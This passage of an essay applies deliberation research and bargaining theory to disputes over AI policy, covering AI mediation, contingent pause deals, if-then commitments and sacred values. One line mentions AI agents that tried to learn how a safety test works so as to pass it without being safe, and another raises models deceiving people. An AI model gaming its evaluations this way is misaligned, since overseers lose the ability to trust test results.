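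Defenders of deliberation mostly reply by widening it. John Dryzek would admit testimony and rhetoric as long as speakers connect their own experience to a more general point and don't coerce anyone. Moderators can invite quiet members to speak, and organisers can open with personal accounts before any expert appears. In the 21 deliberative polls, opinions did not regularly move towards those of the more privileged members. This is some evidence against the worry that the privileged win, but it doesn't show that the others felt heard or address objections to the agenda itself.

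### AI as a mediator

Human mediators are expensive and can serve only a few groups at a time, so Tessler, Bakker and others at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member first writes a short opinion in private. One language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

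To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority view.

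Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a split of three to two scores 20 and four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40, so this is roughly equivalent to one switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change when other participants only read and rated one another's opinions.

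Mediation, rather than AI, may have caused the views to converge, since they also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won. Anyone who can hear each side privately and draft a statement both will sign may get a similar result. The machine's advantage is doing this in seconds for many groups.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people in a virtual assembly, which met for three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses and no stage for establishing facts, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that begins with a false belief about AI could agree on a well-written statement of it.

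Minority views are the other concern. In the experiments, minority members made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. By contrast, when 18 language models summarised opinions from a pool of 3,000 in a test described in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The chance to criticise a draft probably explains part of the difference. The counting rule also matters, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers can adjust it to give minorities more influence. In talks about AI, the parties would want to choose that rule themselves.

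Critics have questioned the system's aim as well as its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not treat consensus as the goal that should guide a discussion. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of target and training data already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated such criticism, saying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement.

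Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another possibility in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that participants trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. The participants did know that an algorithm had written the statements. People seem less trusting elsewhere, as Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it.

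People would probably distrust an AI mediator more in a dispute about AI itself. A campaigner has good reason to refuse a mediator built by one of the companies they are negotiating with, and someone who thinks advanced models may deceive people will not want one to draft the treaty. If the parties do use an AI mediator, each should be able to inspect it and to have a person redraft the text.

A less intrusive use of AI is to help people prepare for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a policy online in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.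 One of the policies was police use of live facial recognition.

The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, with more developed reasons and more respect for counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. Chatbot users tended to change their opinions while reflecting, and the others during the discussion. The effect is small, and a language model scored the discussions, though the researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand. But the chatbot doesn't supply conclusions, so it avoids most of the objections to the Habermas Machine.

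Replacing the participants with AI agents is a much worse idea. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the starting answers of people in 100 real groups. In the fairest comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found that simulated citizens changed their positions about as much when they couldn't see what the others had written as when they could. A convener might use such simulations to collect arguments before a meeting, but not to predict what the participants will decide.

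### From citizens to committed advocates

Nearly all this evidence comes from people with no public position to defend. Many had probably thought little about the issue before, so a good briefing could tell them something new. The specialists and forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 hardly changed their minds, and the British assembly's views on Brexit didn't change either. Advocates also have audiences, so a developer's representative may have to oppose an inspection clause they privately find reasonable because their employer is watching.

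The nearest case with committed people comes from a much harder conflict. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online process that involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues, then a joint one. Participants wrote statements anonymously and voted on one another's. One selection method ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, so a statement with 85% support on one side and 84% on the other would rank above one with 95% and 40%. Language models condensed the best statements, experts reviewed the results, and participants voted again. At least 84% on every side backed the final set, which included joint demands to world leaders.

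Such high agreement is impressive during a war, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The participants were peacebuilders, who already believed in working with the other side. The method also searches for statements that everyone likes, so agreement on the final list is a poor measure of how much they still disagreed on. Konya and colleagues call it a case study and had little opportunity to run controlled comparisons.

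Some of the procedure should still work with advocates on AI, because separate meetings, anonymous proposals and a rule that no side can win by numbers alone don't depend on anyone having an open mind. The advocates probably won't change their opinions, so a convener who seats committed advocates should ask them for proposals the other side could accept, and judge the meeting by those proposals instead of by a survey of beliefs before and after.

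## Bargaining when the parties believe different things

Advocates who will not change their minds can still make a deal, as long as each prefers the terms to having no deal. A party's disagreement point is what it gets without a deal. For a developer this might be a race against its rivals, and for a safety group another year of campaigning. The range of possible agreements consists of all the terms that every party prefers to its disagreement point. If there are no such terms, a mediator cannot find a deal.

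Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can refuse to share and start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state. Neither will accept less than $30, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. This range of splits exists because fighting would destroy $40 that the states could otherwise share. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if the states agree on the odds, are not risk-seeking, and can divide what they are arguing about.

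The range doesn't settle who gets how much. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the terms that maximize the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions: no other available terms would be better for every party, parties in identical positions are treated alike, the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, and removing options the rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. In Fearon's example, the rule gives each state $50. If war cost the second state $40 instead of $20, war would be worth only $10 to it, and the rule would give it $40 and its rival $60.

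The formula therefore gives less to the party with more to lose if talks fail. This puts anyone who thinks an AI race could kill everybody at a disadvantage against a sceptic who thinks a race would only be expensive. The more fearful party would have to concede a great deal, even if its fear is mistaken. That gives negotiators a reason to understate such fears, but safety advocates can hardly do so after publicising theirs for years.

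### How optimism removes the range

Consider a hypothetical race between two developers for a prize worth 100. The first puts its chance of winning at 70% and the second puts its own at 60%, so at least one is too optimistic. If racing costs each developer 10, the first expects to gain 60 and the second expects 50. Neither will accept less than it expects from racing, so no split of 100 satisfies both. If racing costs each developer 20, they will accept 50 and 40. Nash's rule divides the remaining 10 equally, giving them 55 and 45.

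*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), a review of research on such cases, states the general condition: no deal is possible when the parties' excess optimism is greater than their combined costs as a share of the prize. In the example, the two sides' estimates of their chances add up to 130%, so the excess is 30%. The combined costs are 20% of the prize in the first case and 40% in the second. Most of this research concerns lawsuits, where both sides often expect to win. Princeton University spent more than $40 million on legal fees before it settled with the Robertson family in 2008.

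Two developers may therefore reach a deal even if they still disagree about who would win, provided both decide that racing is more dangerous than they had thought. In the example, adding 10 to each developer's estimate of the cost would be enough. But each has to count the danger as harm to itself, and a developer may not do that if it expects the public to bear most of the damage.

Agreement may also be harder when the winner takes everything. Yildiz describes a result by James Andreoni and Madoff that compares a court that awards the full sum or nothing with one that awards an amount in proportion to the strength of the case. Under their assumptions, optimistic litigants who fail to settle when the award is proportional would also fail when it is all or nothing, but the reverse does not always hold. By the same reasoning, two developers who think the first superhuman system will capture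 the whole market should find it harder to agree than two who expect their market shares to depend on the quality of their products.

Fearon considers three reasons why states might overestimate their chances in war. Leaders may believe their own side's rhetoric, analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each side may know something the other doesn't, such as its plans or the strength of its army. Fearon counts only the last as fully rational, since he follows the theorists who assume a common prior. States could resolve this last kind of disagreement by sharing what they know, but they often don't, because each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength. Similarly, an AI developer could prove that it is ahead by revealing its training methods, but then its rival could copy them.

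Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism can make rational parties fight. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proposed a class of models and proved that war never occurs in them. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2010), Slantchev and Tarar defend the older view that mutual optimism can cause war. They object that Fey and Ramsay's models let one side impose peace on an opponent who prefers war. The objection seems right for AI, because a developer that stops training cannot make its rivals stop.

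### When optimists agree at once, and when they wait

Excessive optimism doesn't always delay a deal. Yildiz proved this in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) for negotiations in which chance decides who makes each offer. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar that loses 40% of its value every day. Whoever makes the day's offer has an advantage, because the other person loses money by refusing. Each person is certain that they will make every offer from tomorrow onwards.

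Two people are splitting a dollar that will be worth 60 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each expects to be the one making the offer tomorrow, when the other would have to accept anything. Each therefore expects to get the full 60 cents by waiting. They won't agree today, because no split of a dollar gives both of them 60 cents.

If they have four days, they agree at once, because the deadlock they expect later leaves neither much to gain by holding out. On day three they would be in the position just described, with one day left, and would fail to agree. Both know this on day two, so anyone who refuses an offer that day expects to wait until day four, when the dollar will have only 36% of its day-two value. The person making the offer on day two can therefore give the other person 36% and keep 64%. The dollar will be worth 60 cents on day two, so each person expects to get 64% of 60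 cents, or about 38 cents, by waiting. Together they expect about 77 cents, which is less than the dollar they can split today, so they can agree on a split.

Yildiz's general result is that two parties agree immediately if both know they will stay optimistic for long enough. But he describes several cases the result doesn't cover, and talks about AI may resemble all of them. Parties may be optimistic about an alternative to any deal, such as winning a race. They may not know each other's beliefs, in which case a party can benefit from building a reputation for confidence. They may also expect to learn something during the talks.

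In work published in 2004, Yildiz argued that a party who is sure of a strong position also expects new information to prove it to the other side, so each waits for the other to change its mind. They settle once learning has slowed so much that waiting is no longer worthwhile. By then, in his model, they may have lost about 17% of what they are dividing. The loss can be larger when there is a deadline, because if both expect to be in a strong position at the last minute, they may wait until then and lose about half.

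The worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023 had the same reason to wait. A new model or test result arrives every few weeks, so the parties nearly always have something to wait for. A convener can try to remove this reason by making the deal's terms depend on the result they expect.

### Promises that depend on what happens

A contingent commitment is a promise to act only if a specified, observable event happens. Such promises can turn a difference in beliefs into a reason to agree. In another invented example, two parties are considering a pause in training. Each would lose 10 by pausing, whether or not the model is dangerous, and gain 30 if it is. A concerned party puts the chance of danger at 60% and a sceptic at 10%. An unconditional pause is worth 0.6 × 30 − 10 = +8 to the concerned party and 0.1 × 30 − 10 = −7 to the sceptic, who refuses.

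Now suppose they can test the model, which reduces each party's payoff by 1, and they agree to pause only if the test finds danger. If the test is perfect, they pause only when pausing is worthwhile. The concerned party expects 0.6 × 20 − 1 = +11, and the sceptic expects 0.1 × 20 − 1 = +1. Both prefer this deal to no deal, and the concerned party also prefers it to an unconditional pause.

Real tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. If *p* is a party's probability of danger, *d* the share of real dangers that the test detects, and *f* the share of safe models that set it off, the deal is worth 20*pd* − 10(1 − *p*)*f* − 1 to that party. These are the values for several tests:

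| Deal | Concerned party | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | +8 | −7 |
| Perfect test | +11 | +1 |
| Detects 90%, 5% false alarms | +9.6 | +0.35 |
| Detects 90%, 20% false alarms | +9 | −1 |
| Detects 60%, 5% false alarms | +6 | −0.25 |

Even if the test detects every danger, the sceptic leaves once false alarms exceed about 11%. If there are no false alarms, the concerned party prefers the unconditional pause once detection falls below 75%. The sceptic won't accept an unconditional pause, though, so the concerned party should settle for a much weaker test if the alternative is nothing. The sceptic also won't accept a test that catches fewer than half of all dangers, because they expect too few dangers for such a test to be worthwhile.

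Both sides in a dispute about such a deal should therefore want a better test, which makes testing a more promising subject for talks than the probability of danger. But a better test may be hard to achieve, because a system that learns how a test works, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do, may be able to pass it without being safe.

A good test also makes the promise easier to keep. After an alarm from the test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, Bayes' rule raises the sceptic's probability of danger from 10% to 67%. A pause is then worth 0.67 × 30 − 10, or about +10, to the sceptic, so they want to go through with it. With 20% false alarms, the sceptic's probability rises only to 33%, and the pause is worth nothing to them. This assumes the sceptic still accepts the test after the result goes against them. The parties should therefore write down in advance what counts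 as an alarm and who decides.

Lawyers use a similar device. Yildiz describes "high-low" contracts, in which the two sides to a lawsuit go to trial but agree beforehand on a high payment if the defendant loses and a low one if the defendant wins. They still pay for a trial because each side expects to win and wants to bet on the verdict. The contract protects both from an extreme award.

### What became of the developers' if-then commitments

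Since 2023, AI developers have made contingent promises called if-then commitments. Usually, a company promises that if a model reaches some dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it continues. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

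These promises appeal to people with different beliefs. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away expects the promise to be a small burden, and someone who expects them next year thinks it will soon apply. But the companies made the promises without a counterparty. Each company chose its own thresholds, ran most of the tests, and could rewrite the policy.

The weakness of this arrangement was clear by February 2026, when Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the invented example, a party that loses 10 by pausing when everyone stops may lose 40 when rivals carry on, and then the pause isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. Fearon calls such cases commitment problems. Both sides would prefer a deal that both keep,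 but each would gain by breaking it, or fears that the other will.

OpenAI's promises had more effect on what it did. In August 2026 it paused any internal work on its model GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its own framework. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. It began releasing the model two days later. A supporter of the framework can say that the threshold worked because it changed who could use which capabilities, though a critic can reply that OpenAI alone decided which safeguards were enough.

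It therefore seems worth asking for if-then commitments that bind several developers at once, with an outside body running the test. Governments could make such commitments to each other too. The AI incident channel that the United States announced after talks with China in September 2026 might one day help each country learn whether a trigger had occurred.

### Agreement that rests on a mistake

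Differing beliefs can make a deal possible, but they can also make a bad deal look attractive to everyone. Suppose two developers are each 85% sure of winning a race, where winning is worth +10 and losing −20 (also invented numbers). Each expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = +5.5, so both want to race. But one will win and the other will lose, so their payoffs will add up to −10. If they agreed on the first developer's probability of winning, whatever it was, their expected payoffs would also add up to −10, and at least one of them would expect to lose 5 or more.

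Economists usually hold that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too, a rule they call the Pareto principle. The philosopher Philippe Mongin challenges this rule in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people hope the bridge will bring in foreign goods and ideas that sweep away the old way of life. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing much. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups disagree about both what it will do and whether the old way of life should survive. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and argues that a foreign organisation willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat it as a reason to build.

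Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference isn't a reason. The observer can only use the people's own reasons, and when these conflict, they don't jointly support any ranking. Mongin concludes that the vote leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

A deal about AI could easily be of this kind. A developer and a safety group might both support a public test of a new model, because the developer is sure the model will pass and that this will end calls for regulation, while the group is sure it will fail and that this will lead to a ban. One of them will be disappointed and may then refuse to accept the result. A convener who knows both parties' reasons can at least foresee this.

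Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for separating bets from other trades. They compare two mathematically identical exchanges. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because Ann puts the chance at two thirds and Bill at one third. Tastes can't be wrong, so nobody has a reason to talk Alice or Bob out of the swap. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no single belief would make both of them want the bet.

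Under their test, everyone must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one belief, which none of them has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. In another of their examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and an investor thinks the chance is 30%. She doesn't want to risk her own money, so she gives him half the profits in return for funding. This deal passes because it lets them share a risk, and both would still want it if they agreed that the chance was 90%.

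The pause with a perfect test also passes. It is worth 20*p* − 1 to each party, so both would want it if they shared any probability of danger above 5%. The race fails because each developer needs more than a two-thirds chance of winning to expect a gain, and under a shared belief they can't both have that chance.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) suggests instead that everyone should prefer the deal whichever party's actual beliefs are used. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the concerned party in the earlier example pays the sceptic 7.5 to accept an unconditional pause. Each then expects to gain 0.5. The deal passes the first test because both would gain if both put the danger at 60%. It fails the second because the concerned party would lose 14.5 at the sceptic's estimate of 10%. The conditional pause passes both tests, which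 is a good reason to prefer it, since its appeal doesn't depend on who is right.

These tests suit people who think in probabilities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original test may be too narrow for people who don't, and many people in the AI dispute refuse to estimate the probability of extinction. It is also unclear who should apply the test. A convener who blocked every deal resting on a mistake would block many that the parties are entitled to make, just as adults are entitled to bet on horses. The case for interfering is much stronger when other people bear the losses, as they would in an AI race.

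Mongin gives a further reason to be careful with unanimous judgements, even purely factual ones. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with a few white balls and many black ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Both then say the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is probably black. An observer who hears both statements can work out that both balls are white, so the total is two and both people are wrong.

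Something similar could happen if two developers each kept a dangerous incident secret and assured a regulator that such incidents were probably isolated. Both would be reasoning well from what they knew. They would discover the mistake by sharing incident reports, which is one of the better arguments for doing so.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

Some agreements create an agent, such as a company, an inspectorate or an AI system, that goes on making decisions for years on behalf of several people. The agent is efficient if no other policy would be better for one person, by that person's own estimate, without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the people have the same beliefs, an efficient agent gives each person's interests a fixed weight. In *Servant of Many Masters*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) proved that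 fixed weights can be inefficient when beliefs differ. An efficient agent then has to evaluate each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and to shift weight over time towards whoever better predicted what the agent has observed.

In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole one is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

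The rule for shifting weight resembles Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what has happened. Suppose a safety group and a developer set up an inspectorate that initially weights their interests equally. In this example, again with invented figures, the group put the chance of a serious incident in the first year at 60%, and the developer put it at 10%. If there is an incident, the weights change to 6:1, so the group's share rises to 86%. If there isn't, they change to 4:9, so the developer's share rises to 69%. At the start of the year, each party expects to have about 64% of the weight, on average, at the end.

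This could make an institution easier to agree on, since each party expects to gain influence. Critch and Russell hope that it might persuade rival countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. But the arrangement is a bet, and the cake policy fails the test that Gilboa and colleagues propose, because no single belief about the colour would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to splitting the cake. Together they get 40 from splitting the cake and 30 from betting it, whatever its colour. An agent that is efficient in Critch and Russell's sense can therefore waste a quarter of the value even though everyone it serves consents to its policy.

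There is still a case for giving more influence to people who predict well, even apart from the bet. If the group foresaw an incident that the developer thought unlikely, the group may understand the technology better. But one incident is weak evidence, and raising the group's influence from 50% to 86% because of it seems hasty. A good record of predicting incidents over a year may also be little evidence that someone can judge the risk of extinction by 2100. And the shift has to follow early warning signs, because extra influence is useless after a catastrophe.

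Critch and Russell state two conditions that would be hard to meet in practice. Each party must know what the other believes and have finished revising its own beliefs in response. Each must also remain willing to uphold the contract after losing the bets in it. A developer whose share had just fallen to 14% would have good reason to leave, so an inspectorate might need to guarantee each party a minimum share. The guarantee would make the inspectorate less efficient in Critch and Russell's sense, but more likely to survive.

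### Trading across moral views

People can also gain from trade because they value different things. *Moral Trade*, a 2015 article by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses trades based on differences in moral views. Someone who cares most about animal suffering might agree to give money to a poverty charity if someone who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. Each makes what they see as a small sacrifice for a larger moral gain.

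Groups that argue about AI have plenty to trade. An AI ethics group may care most about audits of hiring software, and a safety group about tests for dangerous capabilities. If each thinks the other's demand is harmless but a poor use of effort, they can support both. Opponents can trade as well. Political funds for and against AI regulation spend large sums cancelling each other out. If both sides think the two campaigns are equally effective, they could each hold back the same amount and give it to a cause they both support, such as malaria prevention.

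Ord points out that each party to such a trade has to trust that the other will do what they promised, and that the other wouldn't have done it anyway. The second is hard to check. For example, a developer might offer to publish its safety tests in return for support on another issue, even though a new law was about to require it to publish them. People may also exaggerate how much they care about something, or threaten to do something harmful, to get a concession for giving it up.

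Gilboa and colleagues would not object to a trade that depends only on tastes, like the one between apples and bananas. Mongin is stricter and counts unanimity as genuine only if people share values as well as beliefs, so on his view an outsider need not approve of a moral trade just because the parties consent to it. Moral views do differ from a taste for fruit, since people who hold them usually think their opponents are mistaken. But a convener isn't seeking an outsider's approval, and a moral trade has a practical advantage over a bet. Both parties can go on thinking it was worthwhile, because no later event will prove one of them wrong about the facts.

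### What real parties may lack

All these models treat each party as one person with settled aims. Real parties have factions, so a negotiator may accept terms that colleagues later refuse to carry out. Leaders may also gain from a conflict while others suffer the harm. Fearon considers this an important cause of war but leaves it out of his model.

The models also assume that the parties can divide what they are bargaining over. Fearon thinks that states can divide most disputed issues in some way, by paying each other, linking issues or taking turns. He mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But politics can rule out such solutions. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody considered letting two princes reign in alternate years. AI developers could share revenue, computing power or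 access to a model fairly easily, but control over a system that could overpower every rival would be much harder to share. Some people also refuse to trade certain values, whatever they are offered.

Agreements about AI are also hard to enforce. A court will uphold a high-low contract, but no court can make a government honour a promise to pause, and a voluntary policy binds a company only until the company changes it. Each party therefore has to still want to keep the terms after the test result is in or its rival has fallen behind. This favours deals made in small steps, where each party gains something soon after giving something up, over a large concession now in return for a promise about 2030.

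Finally, the models count only the negotiating parties' gains and losses. If two developers avoided a race by splitting a market 55 to 45, both would be satisfied and the agreement would meet Nash's rule. But they might have reached it by promising not to report each other's accidents, which could harm people outside the negotiation.

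## Values people will not trade and offers they distrust

When money is added to an offer, some people take it as an attempt to buy them, and their opposition hardens. The bargaining models leave out this reaction, since they assume that adding money can only improve an offer. If a developer wants to automate a hospital's night shift and adds a retraining fund, the nurses' union in those models should like the plan better with the fund than without it, even if it still refuses.

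An offer can involve a sacred value, one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material gain. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of trade-off. Paying for a house is a routine trade-off between ordinary goods. Deciding which of two dying children gets the only available liver is a tragic trade-off, because both lives are sacred. Weighing a child's life against a hospital's budget is a taboo trade-off, which many people think nobody should even consider.

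In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Their average outrage at him, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 1.5 if he quickly chose to save the boy and 3.4 if he made the same choice after long thought. When he instead had to choose which of two boys would get a single liver, outrage was lower after long thought (3.2) than after a quick decision (4.4). A company that announces it has carefully weighed the risk of human extinction against its profits may therefore anger people more than if it had never mentioned the profits.

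Refusals to trade a value are not always as firm as they sound. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, a hospital board that limits spending on transplants may meet less opposition if it talks about the other patients the money will save.

### Money and symbolic concessions in a real conflict

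In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in the study, and some said they would refuse however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and more than 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

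The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. These are two of the deals:

| Version | Deal for settlers | Deal for students |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise alone | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| With a material incentive | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
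| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel also declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts, but increased both among absolutists. The incentive in another deal presented to the settlers was a life free of war and terrorism, and it backfired in the same way. Ginges and colleagues think that people follow a rule against measuring a sacred value on a material scale, and that a larger incentive makes an attempt to do so more obvious.

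The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half. For example, if 40% would have reacted that way to the compromise alone, about 26% would do so after the concession. Yet the concession had little practical value. The settlers' deal already kept refugees out of Israel, and the concession did not make participants more confident that the two sides would carry out the terms. Ginges and colleagues attribute the effect to the other side also giving up something sacred.

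People who feel less anger at a hypothetical deal might still reject a real one. The drop in absolutist settlers' support for violence after a symbolic concession was also only borderline significant, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, only about 90 absolutist settlers read each version.

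In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) put similar questions to political leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk, a senior Hamas official, rejected a deal without a right of return, and did so more emphatically when American aid was added. He said an apology was important, "but only as a beginning". Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was open to a deal if Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. But he also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of missile range. For these leaders, a symbolic concession could open serious talks, but the talks would still have to deal with land, money and security.

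Atran says his team has found similar backfire effects in other countries. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him on one example, Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no clear religious meaning at first. This case matters for AI because it shows that a technology can apparently become sacred within a few decades. But most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, so independent replications would be valuable.

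*What Sustains Wars*, which draws on the same research, concludes that business-like negotiations in such conflicts would probably fail. This seems too strong, since some people do respond to the harm a conflict may cause. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that information about a future threat to democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. They may have seen a choice between two values they held dear, which would make the trade-off tragic instead of taboo.

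### Which positions on AI may be sacred

No one seems to have run an experiment comparing how people respond to the same compromise about AI when it is offered alone, with money, or with a symbolic concession. The existing evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for some positions than for others.

Human control over lethal decisions is a likely candidate for a value people will not trade. Leo XIV has called handing these decisions to machines "not permissible", which leaves no room for a trade. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, measures such principled opposition with statements like "machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control". Its questions separate moral rejection from worries about consequences, such as civilian deaths. But someone could agree with every statement and still allow an exception for a system that shoots down incoming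 missiles, so agreement alone does not show that the value is sacred.

Some people also believe that certain work belongs to humans. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation in about 30% of them today, and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than a person, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind the second question, which is that objections about performance fade as the technology improves, while objections of principle persist. The increase from 30% to 58% suggests that many objections are about performance. Objections to automating the remaining 42% need not all be matters of principle, since some respondents may have feared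 unemployment or doubted that AI would ever be so good.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared two roles for AI, making moral decisions and checking that people comply with moral rules. Among 302 participants, preference for AI averaged 34 for making the decisions and 47 for checking compliance. The gap is only about a third of a standard deviation, so opinions overlapped a great deal, but it suggests that someone who objects to an AI judge may accept an AI that checks whether judges follow the rules.

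There seems to be no survey evidence of this kind on the refusal to gamble with extinction. Many people who fear extinction discuss it in terms of probabilities and trade-offs. Others say that no company has the right to risk everyone's life, whatever the odds. An offer of faster medical progress might win over some of the first group and offend the second.

No study has directly tested whether people will trade away national sovereignty over AI either, and the nearest parallel is the Iranian case. The evidence on the freedom to build comes from a small part of Tetlock and colleagues' work. They asked politically active students about selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but the twelve libertarians hardly minded. In their written answers, the libertarians directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies" who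 invent harms to justify regulation. Some accelerationists may feel the same about a licensing scheme, but twelve students from the early 1990s are weak evidence for that.

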